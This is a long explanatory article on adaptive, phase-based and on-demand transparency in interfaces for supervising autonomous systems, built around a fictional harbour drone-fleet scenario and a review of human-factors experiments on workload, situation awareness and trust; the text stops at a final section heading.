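# Adaptive and on-demand transparency: varying how much an autonomous system shows its operator

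## What does it mean for an autonomous system to vary how much it shows?

Adaptive and on-demand transparency are ways of designing an autonomous system's interface so that it can vary how much information it gives the operator. The system might be a fleet of drones or an automated cockpit. Transparency is the extent to which the interface lets the operator understand the system's state, reasoning, plans and expected outcomes. The interface may show more detail when the operator asks for it, adjust to signs that the operator has too much to do, or change with the phase of the task. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the research comes from military and aviation laboratories.

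An operator at a naval base is in charge of six uncrewed vehicles (two drones, two ground vehicles and two patrol boats) one night when a sentry reports an unlit boat near the harbour mouth. A software agent, a program that can assess a situation and propose or take action without step-by-step instructions, recommends Plan A, which sends Drone 1 and Boat 2. It also offers Plan B, which uses the slower Drone 2. The operator has about a minute to accept or reject Plan A. At the start of the shift, a technician mentioned that Drone 1's thermal camera had failed, but nobody entered the fault in the agent's records. This fictional case follows the pattern of IMPACT, a US military project to let one person direct many different vehicles, which *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses as a worked example.

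The operator's job here is supervisory control, which means monitoring the vehicles, receiving feedback and giving commands for what they should do next, rather than steering them. Armed forces want this arrangement because it lets one person run several vehicles. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes how this demands the operator's attention, since the vehicles differ in their abilities and limits and plans need frequent revision.

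Workload is the demand on a person's limited mental capacity, and it depends partly on time. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) defines it as the stress of accomplishing a task within a particular time. Ten lines of text are easy to read in five minutes but a burden when the operator has only one minute.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, whose 1995 theory most of this literature follows, divided it into perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, works out from their spacing and position what they are trying to do, and judges how likely they are to attack. The harbour operator needs this awareness of both the unlit boat and the agent.

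Trust is the operator's attitude that the agent will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm. Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, which is high when the automation is reliable and low when it is not, so they expect a transparent display of an unreliable agent to reduce trust. To check calibration, they compare whether the operator accepted or rejected each recommendation with whether it was correct. Accuracy of automation use is how often the operator accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones. Compliance is how often the operator accepts recommendations, whether or not they are correct. An operator who approves every plan is fully compliant but also approves the wrong ones, such as a plan to send a drone that cannot see in the dark on tonight's mission.

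### The three SAT levels

Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a quality of the interface, whereas Bhaskara describes it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and intends. The difference matters once a display can vary, because an interface that makes the agent's reasoning available is transparent under the first definition even if the operator never looks at it.

Chen and colleagues built the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on Endsley's theory. It sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels. For Plan A, the harbour console might show the following.

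| SAT level | What the operator learns | On the harbour console |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current state and plan | What the agent is trying to do | Drone 1 and Boat 2 go to the harbour mouth; dashed lines on the map mark their routes; gauges give fuel and speed |
| 2. Reasoning | Why the agent prefers this plan | Drone 1 is the faster drone; its thermal camera suits a night search; Boat 2 is the nearest boat with enough fuel |
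| 3. Projected outcomes and uncertainty | What to expect if the plan goes ahead | Drone 1 arrives in 4 minutes and Boat 2 in 9; the chance of finding the boat is 85 per cent; the boat may change course |

Only level 2 shows the operator that Plan A depends on the thermal camera. The level 3 figures look reassuring because the agent computed them assuming that the camera works.

The same content can take many forms. Chen and colleagues describe consoles on which a larger icon marks a vehicle better suited to the task, and a wide margin around a projected path shows uncertainty about how the vehicle will carry out the plan. Other displays use plain sentences. The examples Bhaskara collects include a bare recommendation to change a convoy's route, the same recommendation with "Dense Fog" as the reason, and the statement "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

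Unlike Endsley's levels, SAT levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. A designer can therefore vary transparency by adding or removing a level without rebuilding the rest of the display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* later expanded the model to cover transparency in both directions, so that the agent also has information about the human. A display needs this information to adjust itself to its operator.

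### Who decides, what triggers a change, and what changes

Designs differ first in who decides how much to show. If the designer decides before anyone uses the system, the result is a persistent display, which shows a fixed set of information all the time. The harbour console, for example, might show all three levels for both plans all night, whether the operator is idle or has four alarms open. A console that always shows only level 1 is also persistent.

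A designer can also fix a different level for each phase of the task, which is called phase-based transparency. The console shows everything while the operator compares patrol plans early in the evening, then drops to levels 1 and 3 during an interception. In the review afterwards, it shows the reasoning again so that the operator can find out why the agent chose Drone 1. Airliners already work partly in this way, as Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) note in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, because their alerting systems routinely suppress minor warnings during take-off and landing. *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (2026) similarly recommends that screens for people who steer robots remotely adapt in real time, presenting and emphasising only what is critical to the current state of the task, such as the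 distance to obstacles.

With adaptable transparency, the operator sets how much the system shows. The harbour console might have a switch with three positions: the plan alone, the plan with reasons, and everything. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, use the term for letting people select transparency information for themselves. On-demand transparency is its finest-grained form, in which a detail appears only when the operator asks for it. For example, clicking on Drone 1 opens the line about the thermal camera. Chen and colleagues see a drawback in one common version, the drill-down menu, because its contents disappear when the operator moves off it and the operator then has to remember the values.

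With adaptive transparency, the system decides how much to show based on an estimate of the operator's state or of the situation. The harbour console might count open alarms and radio calls, hide the reasoning when the count is high, and restore it when the count falls. *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) lists workload among the most popular mental states to adapt to. The system could also adapt to trust. If the operator has approved the last ten plans within two seconds each, the console could put the reasons in front of the approve button.

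The operator and the system can also share control over how much is shown. Feigh and colleagues describe an older distinction from electronic warfare between emergency changes, which the automation makes on its own, and executive changes, which need the human's approval. A console could likewise offer to hide the system's reasoning and do so only if the operator approves.

What triggers a change is separate from who decides on it. The trigger may be a request, an estimate of workload or trust, time pressure, the start of a new phase, or an abnormal event. Feigh and colleagues group triggers for adaptive systems by where the information comes from: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, or time and place. Their example of an abnormal event is an engine fire, during which a cockpit might block all interruptions except the most essential alerts. They also note that earlier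 work focused more on what starts an adaptation than on how long it should last and what should end it. If the harbour console hides the agent's reasoning in response to the sentry's report, the designer still has to choose whether to show it again when the operator's workload falls or when the boats return.

An autonomous system can vary the amount of information it shows or the SAT level of that information. The two are distinct, since the console can stay at level 2 but show less by giving reasons for Plan A alone. It can also change the wording, from a sentence about the camera to the two words "thermal camera", the modality, from text to speech, or the timing, by holding the reasons back until the operator has finished a radio call. Feigh and colleagues describe a system for soldiers, the Communications Scheduler, that changes both when messages are delivered and who initiates their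 delivery. It normally sends messages to the soldier as they arrive, but when it detects high workload, the soldier has to request them when there is time.

To choose a modality, a system needs to know more than the operator's overall workload. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) argues that a system needs an estimate of each component of workload, including speech, to know how to alter the interaction. An operator already talking on two radio channels has little use for a spoken explanation, even if their eyes are free. The same paper treats underload, like overload, as a state to correct, so an adaptive console might reasonably show more during a quiet night watch.

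### Changing the display and changing who does the task

Adaptive automation, in its older and narrower sense, changes who does the task. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) describes the options as levels of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate, human or machine. At the highest level, the subordinate plans and acts with no duty to report. At the next level down, it must tell the supervisor what it has done. Below that is a level where the supervisor may override the subordinate while it acts, followed by one where the supervisor must approve its plan before it starts. At the next level, the subordinate only makes a recommendation, and the supervisor chooses who will carry it out. At the monitoring level, the supervisor plans and the subordinate offers criticism. At the lowest level, the supervisor delegates nothing.

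The harbour agent works at the approval level, so Drone 1 stays on the ground until the operator accepts Plan A. Under adaptive automation, the system might respond to a rise in alarms by moving the agent up to the override level, where Drone 1 takes off unless the operator stops it. This change involves a handoff, a transfer of a task between operator and automation, which is voluntary if the operator confirms it and forced if the system imposes it. Under adaptive transparency, the agent might still wait for approval while the console stops showing why it selected Drone 1, so the operator still makes the decision but has less information to base it on.

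One estimate of the operator's state can guide changes to both what a system does and how much it shows. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) describes a camera-based assessment of people who assemble parts alongside a robot. Depending on which signs of workload dominate, the robot may slow its handovers or take on different tasks, or the designer may have reason to simplify the information the worker sees.

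Adaptive transparency grew out of adaptive automation. In 1988 William Rouse proposed a framework for what researchers then called adaptive aiding, and for years most schemes moved tasks between human and machine. In 2012 Feigh and colleagues also included changes in what a display shows and how people interact with it. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), which varies transparency dynamically, cites Rouse's work and a later study of adaptive automation in aviation. As a result of this history, the terms are still used loosely. Feigh and colleagues also use "adaptive automation" for display changes, and Kohn and colleagues count the level of automation among the things an adaptive interface adjusts. A claim that adaptive automation reduces workload may therefore concern a machine that took over some of the work, in which case it is not evidence about displays.

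### Why the amount is hard to choose

Detail helps people catch errors, but it takes time to read. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) states that coarse information often harms decision time, trust, situation awareness and performance, while detailed information typically raises cognitive load. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that the usual goal of transparency makes no sense if taken literally, because in most circumstances people cannot follow everything the automation does, and why, and still save any mental effort by using it.

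Chen and colleagues observe that a projection can spare the operator a calculation, as the four-minute arrival time does here. But they expect workload to rise overall with the amount of information shown. Experiments with fixed displays have since measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding information.

Pressure makes both effects larger. Given ten minutes, the harbour operator could telephone the technician or compare the drones' equipment lists, so an unexplained recommendation would do little harm. With one minute, the operator only has time to check the agent using the console, and the line about the thermal camera is more useful than at any other point in the night. Reading it is also more disruptive then, because four other vehicles need watching and the unlit boat is moving. A high workload estimate is therefore not enough to determine whether the console should show less to save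 time or show the reasoning more prominently to prevent a mistake.

All of the designs have this problem. With a persistent display, the operator has to find the camera among everything else on the screen. On-demand detail appears only when the operator asks for it. Feigh and colleagues warn that automation the operator has to start takes time and attention that may be unavailable, so operators may skip the detail just when they need it. Adaptive transparency removes the need to ask, but it depends on the estimate and on the rule that turns the estimate into a display. A phase-based console needs neither the estimate nor that rule, but it depends on a designer's guess, made months earlier, about what an interception would require. If the designer followed the suggestion that levels 1 and 3 can be enough when time is short, the operator sees a four-minute arrival and an 85 per cent chance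 of success, but nothing about the camera.

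## What does a permanent display of the system's reasoning cost and gain?

A console that shows all three SAT levels all night is the simplest solution to the harbour operator's problem, since nobody has to decide when to show the line about the thermal camera. Varying the display is worthwhile only if this simple design has a drawback. Researchers often expected it to increase workload, but most of their experiments found no increase. There is better evidence that people take time to read the reasoning and that it draws their attention away from other tasks.

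### What 17 experiments found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on how transparency affects operators. The experiments compared less and more transparent versions of automation in safety-critical work. The oldest dates from 2014, and the literature search ended in January 2021. About half of the experiments concerned military tasks, such as controlling drones. The rest concerned cars, civil aviation, civil defence, robots and a nuclear plant.

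Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness. Greater transparency improved it in some, made no difference in others, and reduced it in none. Workload rose in only two experiments. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on a display with extra symbols. In the other, people supervising a robot rated the task as more demanding, mainly on a scale for physical demand, and the experimenters attributed this to the extra text. Elsewhere workload stayed the same or fell.

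The effect of transparency on performance depended on the operator's job. Four experiments tested how accurately people accepted or rejected an agent's proposals, and transparency improved accuracy in three of them. People responded to proposals more slowly in one experiment, faster in two and at about the same speed in another. People who supervised automation and stepped in when necessary mostly did better with more transparency, often with less workload. For people who only watched the automation, van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear pattern, partly because these participants did little that experimenters could score.

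These findings are counts of how many experiments found each result, because the original papers reported their statistics too unevenly for a pooled estimate. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other laypeople, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants. An experiment with ten participants can easily miss a real rise in workload, so a finding of "no effect" from a small sample is weak evidence that transparency doesn't increase workload.

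The results also depend on how awareness and workload are measured. Some experimenters freeze the simulation and ask factual questions about it, using the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Others ask participants to rate their own awareness. In one experiment in the review that used both methods, transparency improved the answers to the factual questions but not the self-ratings, which may reflect confidence more than awareness. Experimenters usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. Its six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, measure how hard the work felt rather than how long it took.

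### Catching a wrong plan

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave college students a decision much like the harbour operator's decision whether to approve Plan A. Each student commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for every mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Drone 1's failed camera is the same kind of information. Each student completed eight missions with the plan alone, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with projections and uncertainty as well.

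Bhaskara reports that with the reasoning on the screen, the students accepted 87 per cent of the correct plans, 11 percentage points more than with the plan alone, and rejected 67 per cent of the wrong ones, 12 points more. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted about as many correct plans (89 per cent) but rejected 81 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither decision time nor workload rose.

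Compliance is a poor measure of how well a display works. Since five plans in eight were correct, these figures imply that the students made the right decision in about 68 per cent of missions with the plan alone and in about 86 per cent with everything shown. But they accepted the agent's preferred plan almost equally often, in about 64 and 63 per cent of missions, so a researcher who counted only acceptances would have concluded that the display made no difference. Even with all the information, the students still accepted about one wrong plan in five.

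More detail does not always increase the gain. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while doing several other tasks, and an agent suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants followed fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the agent also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared. An hour-old report of fog is hard to act on, since the fog may have cleared or thickened.

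In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and the agent's reasons no longer helped them in general. Among those who saw reasons, people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others. A reason seems to help most when it gives the operator new information that is easy to interpret.

### The time it takes to read

Professional sailors also gained from seeing a system's reasoning, but they took longer to understand it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the display of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's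 decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

Higher transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they needed more time to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers therefore advise care in using such displays for time-critical work. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, whereas the extra seconds would leave the harbour operator less time for four other vehicles.

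Complex traffic generally reduced the navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension, whatever the level of transparency. The exception was their comprehension of the situation, the second of Endsley's levels, which transparency protected from the effect of complexity. A console that hides the system's reasoning whenever the scene becomes complicated would therefore remove it in the conditions where it helped these navigators' understanding most.

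The team had also chosen the information carefully. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, the team observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Five navigators then took part in workshops on the display's design. A display that lists whatever the software records might not have the same benefits.

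Kimberly Stowers and colleagues also found slower decisions when they repeated Mercado's experiment with a modified interface. As before, participants performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise. Mercado's team had conveyed the reasoning through text, a pie chart and the look of the vehicles on the map. Stowers's team moved most of it to a separate area below the map, as text and sliding bars. The new layout may have caused the delay, but the experiments also compared different conditions, because Stowers's team dropped the plan-only condition and separated uncertainty from the other projections.

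### Automation of one component or of a whole procedure

Transparency has both helped nuclear plant operators and made their performance worse. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The first two dealt with automation of individual components, such as interlocks and controllers. The more transparent designs showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and added displays for detailed monitoring and some spoken messages.

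With this added information, the crews reported lower workload, responded faster to disturbances, detected more abnormal readings and achieved more of their goals. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's start-up procedures. In the transparent condition, separate displays showed the crew the agent's current and past actions. These displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and the crews detected fewer abnormal readings and made fewer checks. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

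Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending transparency from components to agents that run whole procedures. The warning applies to the harbour console, whose agent plans for a whole fleet. However, the third experiment changed both the type of automation and where the crews read about it, so they might have done well if the information about the agent had been on the plant displays they were already watching.

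### Army aviators with four tasks at once

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reached the least favourable conclusion about persistent displays. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once at a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights within five seconds, retuning a radio on hearing a call sign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks. An automated assistant could take over any of them and performed each about as well as a novice.

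The assistant estimated workload from a model of the tasks and took no readings from the aviator. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task states. If the score rose above a red line, the assistant selected the task whose removal would reduce workload the most. If it fell below a green line, the assistant selected a task to give back to the aviator.

The experiment varied whether handoffs were voluntary or forced and whether the display was opaque or transparent. With voluntary handoffs, an on-screen switch changed colour to suggest a transfer, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the assistant made the transfer and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent display added a panel that plotted estimated workload against the two thresholds, so the aviator could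 see why a transfer was coming. The panel also let the aviator change, to some extent, how the assistant made its decisions. Every aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues tested workload, situation awareness and trust separately, combining several measures of each. They report that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002) and lowered situation awareness (p = .005), with no reliable effect on trust (p = .098). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true effect. Voluntary handoffs had no reliable effect on workload (p = .205), but they improved situation awareness (p < .001) and trust (p = .002). The researchers recommend that Army aircraft hide the reasoning by default, ask the pilot's consent before a handoff, and offer transparency only on demand or in selected phases.

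The averages they report for individual measures do not fit this account of the display. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The averages with the original signs restored are as follows.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
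| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating on the NASA questionnaire | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension score, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated (per cent) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed reliably between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed. Either the published averages or the conclusion has the wrong sign. The mistake would be easy to make because the researchers combined the measures by principal components analysis, which produces scores with no natural direction, so an analyst has to check separately whether a high combined score means high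 or low workload. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency raises workload.

The transparent display had a mixed effect on situation awareness. Aviators using it were much better at projecting what would happen next, although Vogl and colleagues mostly describe the opaque display as better for projection. Aviators' comprehension was worse with the transparent display, mainly when the assistant forced the handoffs. With voluntary handoffs, comprehension fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

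Eye tracking gives firmer evidence that the panel had a drawback. With the panel on the screen, the aviators looked back less often at the tracking and fuel tasks, which both change continuously, as one would expect if the panel competed for attention with the four other things they had to look at.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger but also has limits. Comprehension was higher with voluntary handoffs on both displays, but one sample question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had made the transfers themselves were well placed to remember. The trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference between the two handoff methods. The clearest difference was that aviators using voluntary handoffs spent less time watching the fuel task while the assistant was doing it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the assistant's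 target score was only about 80 per cent, so aviators who watched it less might have trusted it too much.

The recommendation to show reasoning on demand or in selected phases goes beyond what the researchers tested. Each aviator had the panel for a whole ten-minute block or not at all, and nobody could call it up on demand. The experiment also did not test a more compact permanent display, such as a short reason printed beside each switch. It compared a crowded screen with the same screen plus another panel, so a problem with the panel's size or position would look the same as a problem with transparency.

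### A formula for the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe the trade-off mathematically. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a particular prediction. It chooses a summary Z that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

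I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is everything the system could show, Z is the summary it does show, and Y is what the person needs to predict. Informativeness, I(Y; Z), is the number of bits the summary conveys about Y. Complexity, I(X; Z), is the number of bits of the original detail that remain in the summary. The number β sets how much each bit of complexity counts against the summary.

For example, suppose the harbour console can show two facts about a drone, whether its thermal camera works and whether its tank is full, and each is as likely to be true as false. The operator needs to predict whether the drone can find a boat at night, which we assume depends only on the camera.

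| What the console shows | Informativeness | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Fuel only | 0 bits | 1 bit | −β |
| Camera only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| Camera and fuel | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 − 2β |

The best choice is to show the camera alone if β is between 0 and 1, and to show nothing if β is above 1. The fuel line adds complexity without helping the prediction, so it lowers the total whenever β is positive. A designer could represent a busy operator with a higher β, and an adaptive display would then change β during the task.

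The formula counts bits and does not measure the consequences of a wrong prediction by the operator. In the example, a high enough β removes the line about the camera, even if sending a drone that cannot see would have serious consequences. Sanneman and colleagues point out that informativeness does not distinguish small errors from large ones. In their experiments they replaced it with distortion, the average squared error of the best prediction that the summary allows.

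In two online experiments, each with 45 people in the analysis, participants used maps to learn which squares on a five-by-five grid, or which colours, would earn an automated agent a high reward. Each map divided the squares or colours into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped them by reward, while others used something largely irrelevant, such as a square's column, and so could be equally complex but less useful.

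People understood the rewards better when distortion was low. The correlation between distortion and their ability to rank the features by importance was −0.83 and −0.97 for the two versions of the grid, and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two versions of the colour task. Complexity was more weakly correlated with workload, at 0.53 for one grid and between 0.18 and 0.24 in the other three cases, none of which was statistically significant alone. When the researchers combined the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between participants, workload rose reliably with complexity in both experiments.

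Participants also had to plan the best route for the agent. On the grid, where the map covered the same squares as the route, lower distortion led to better routes. In the colour task, people had to read a colour chart and apply it to a separate grid, and lower distortion did not reliably improve their routes. The formula measures only what a display contains, so it does not account for this extra step. Participants had no time limit and no other vehicles to watch, so the results do not show how high β should be for an operator with one minute to decide.

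### Why the findings conflict

"Transparency" covers very different additions to a screen. Mercado's students saw reasons for the plan they were about to accept or reject. Vogl's aviators saw an assistant's estimate of their workload, which could help them decide whether to hand over a task but did little to help them tune a radio or move fuel. In the forced condition, they had no handoff to approve. In the formula's terms, the panel added complexity but helped less with the predictions the aviators needed to make. A better test of a persistent display would give aviators information about errors in the assistant's work, such as a wrong radio frequency, so that they could correct them.

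Layout could explain some of the unfavourable results. The reasoning had a separate area or panel in Stowers's experiment, where responses were slower, in the third nuclear experiment, where readings were missed, and in the experiment with aviators, who glanced at their tasks less often. Mercado's map and the nuclear component displays placed at least some of the reasoning on or beside the thing it described, and their users benefited without extra workload. None of these experiments varied only the layout, so the pattern only suggests that separate panels are to blame.

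The operator's workload probably matters too, but the evidence does not support a simple rule that busy operators should see less. In 2017, Bhaskara noted that it was still unknown whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. The navigators kept their understanding in complex traffic when they could see the system's reasoning, and nuclear crews responded faster to disturbances with transparent component displays.

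A designer can therefore reduce some of the burden on the operator without varying the display. On the harbour console, the words "needs thermal camera" could appear on Drone 1's icon, while fuel and speed details that do not affect the decision could go elsewhere. The operator would still need time to read the words and connect them with the technician's remark. On most nights the camera works and spending that time brings no benefit, which is the main argument for showing the reason only sometimes. But the agent has no record of the fault, so it cannot detect from its own data that tonight is an exception.

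## Do operators do better when they can ask for more detail?

With on-demand transparency, the harbour operator could leave the agent's reasoning hidden on most nights and display it after remembering the technician's remark. Few researchers have tested this. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that let people select transparency information for themselves.

In the experiments so far, people who could ask for detail sometimes decided faster or trusted the system more, but their decisions were not reliably more accurate. Each team compared being able to ask with a different alternative, and some of these comparisons make it look better than it is.

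### Asking as needed or stepping through everything

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of reaching the same explanation in a multi-vehicle simulation. In one, demand-driven transparency, people requested the information they wanted; in the other, sequential transparency, they had to step through the agent's explanation in a fixed order. People trusted the system more when they could choose, and they performed as well or sometimes better. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in this study asked for the higher level of transparency on 68 per cent of trials.

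Vered's team reported results for 36 students in an early version of the work, published in the workshop volume *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The students used uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An agent offered two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or reject both. Tabs on the screen contained the facts the agent had taken in, its inferences from them, and its predictions with their uncertainty.

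Students who could open the tabs as they wished were right 55 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent with the fixed order, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .31). They responded about 15 per cent faster (p = .04) and gave higher trust ratings (4.04 against 3.66, p = .01). The workshop paper describes the demand-driven version as much easier to use and less work, but the usability scores barely differed (p = .25) and the paper gives no workload score.

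The fixed order is a weak baseline. On a sequential console, the harbour operator would have to click past the fuel and speed figures to reach the camera. A persistent display would already show the camera, so some or all of the time saved may come from skipping steps that such a display does not have. Vered's team did not include a persistent display, so their results support letting people skip parts of an explanation, but not hiding it in the first place.

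### A spoken reason now or on request

Drivers taking back control of a car have seconds to act, and an explanation they must ask for could come too late. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 drivers in a simulated car that mostly drove itself but needed them to take over for events such as fog and roadworks. A humanoid robot served as the car's voice. On one drive it told the driver what was happening or what to do, and then why. On the other it left out the why, but the driver could say "more information" up to twice per event. Everything the robot said was accurate for half of the drivers, while a third of the information it gave the other half was wrong.

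The two agents did not differ in takeover time (p = .91). This comparison is limited because many drivers could have acted before hearing much of an explanation from either agent. The researchers measured from when the robot finished saying "please take over", and drivers responded about two seconds later on average. Inaccurate information made more difference, as drivers who received it took 2.45 seconds to respond, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others.

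With the full message, drivers complied with requests to take over about equally often whether or not the agent's information was accurate (p = .63). With the on-demand agent, those who heard inaccurate information complied less often (p = .035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations encouraged too much trust in an unreliable agent, and that saying less might prevent this.

That conclusion is based on very little evidence, since drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment. Finding a significant result with one agent and not the other does not establish that the agents differed. Even if part of what the robot said was wrong, refusing was not clearly the better decision, because the car asked for help when its automation had reached its limits.

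Drivers reported more effort with the on-demand agent (p = .05), though their overall workload and trust ratings did not differ reliably between the agents. They gave the on-demand agent better scores for speed and for knowing how to interact with it. But 18 of the 30 preferred the full message. Some said it saved them from fetching information, and some thought the extra step could be dangerous under time pressure. The 12 who preferred the on-demand agent liked its brevity and the sense of control.

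All the drivers had the full message on their first drive and the on-demand agent on their second. Taylor and colleagues chose this order so that drivers would know what they could ask for. Because of this order, practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison, and drivers had less reason to ask because they had just heard explanations of similar events. Nine drivers never asked, and only three asked at all five events.

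Operators' preferences are a poor guide to which display is safer. In a simulator experiment, Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that 39 drivers preferred more information, although it may have slowed their response to hazards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a similar conflict among 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. Designs that forced people to think about the advice reduced their overreliance on it compared with showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

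### Choosing between low and high transparency

Only Tatasciore and colleagues compared letting operators choose whether to see more detail with always showing them either sparse or full detail. They expected choice to help because people who decide to open information presumably think it valuable, and so may read it more thoroughly than information that is always shown.

In each mission, a student had about half a minute to decide which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, how much each of these mattered in that mission, and route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right on 80 per cent of missions. On the rest, it had missed a route condition or miscalculated its effect.

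The low-transparency display showed how much weight the adviser gave to each capability. The high-transparency display added which vehicle the adviser rated higher on each capability, with bar charts showing which conditions it had counted and how it had adjusted the scores. Students could therefore catch an error by noticing a condition that was on the map but missing from the chart. Some charts contained errors too small to change the recommendation, so students could not simply reject Plan A whenever they found one.

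In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. Transparency was fixed in 100 of them, half low and half high in random order, and the students chose the level in the other 50. Before each of these 50, they viewed the situation for six seconds without the advice, rated its difficulty, and selected a level. The screen also marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong decision on a high-risk mission cost the student more of a cash bonus.

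The second experiment had 88 new students. The researchers removed the preview and the risk labels and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, students saw the low display first and could click for the high one at any time, which is closer to how a console might offer on-demand transparency.

Students chose high transparency on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it caused no delay and little clutter. Their choices varied widely, with 21 students in the second experiment never choosing it and 12 always choosing it.

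In the first experiment, the missions on which students chose high transparency had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others. Students chose high transparency on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, which was not a reliable difference (p = .10). The researchers had reason to expect a larger effect, because an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of bonus found that people checked advice more often when the risk was high. That experiment was apparently the one in Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*.

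### Better judgement or readier agreement?

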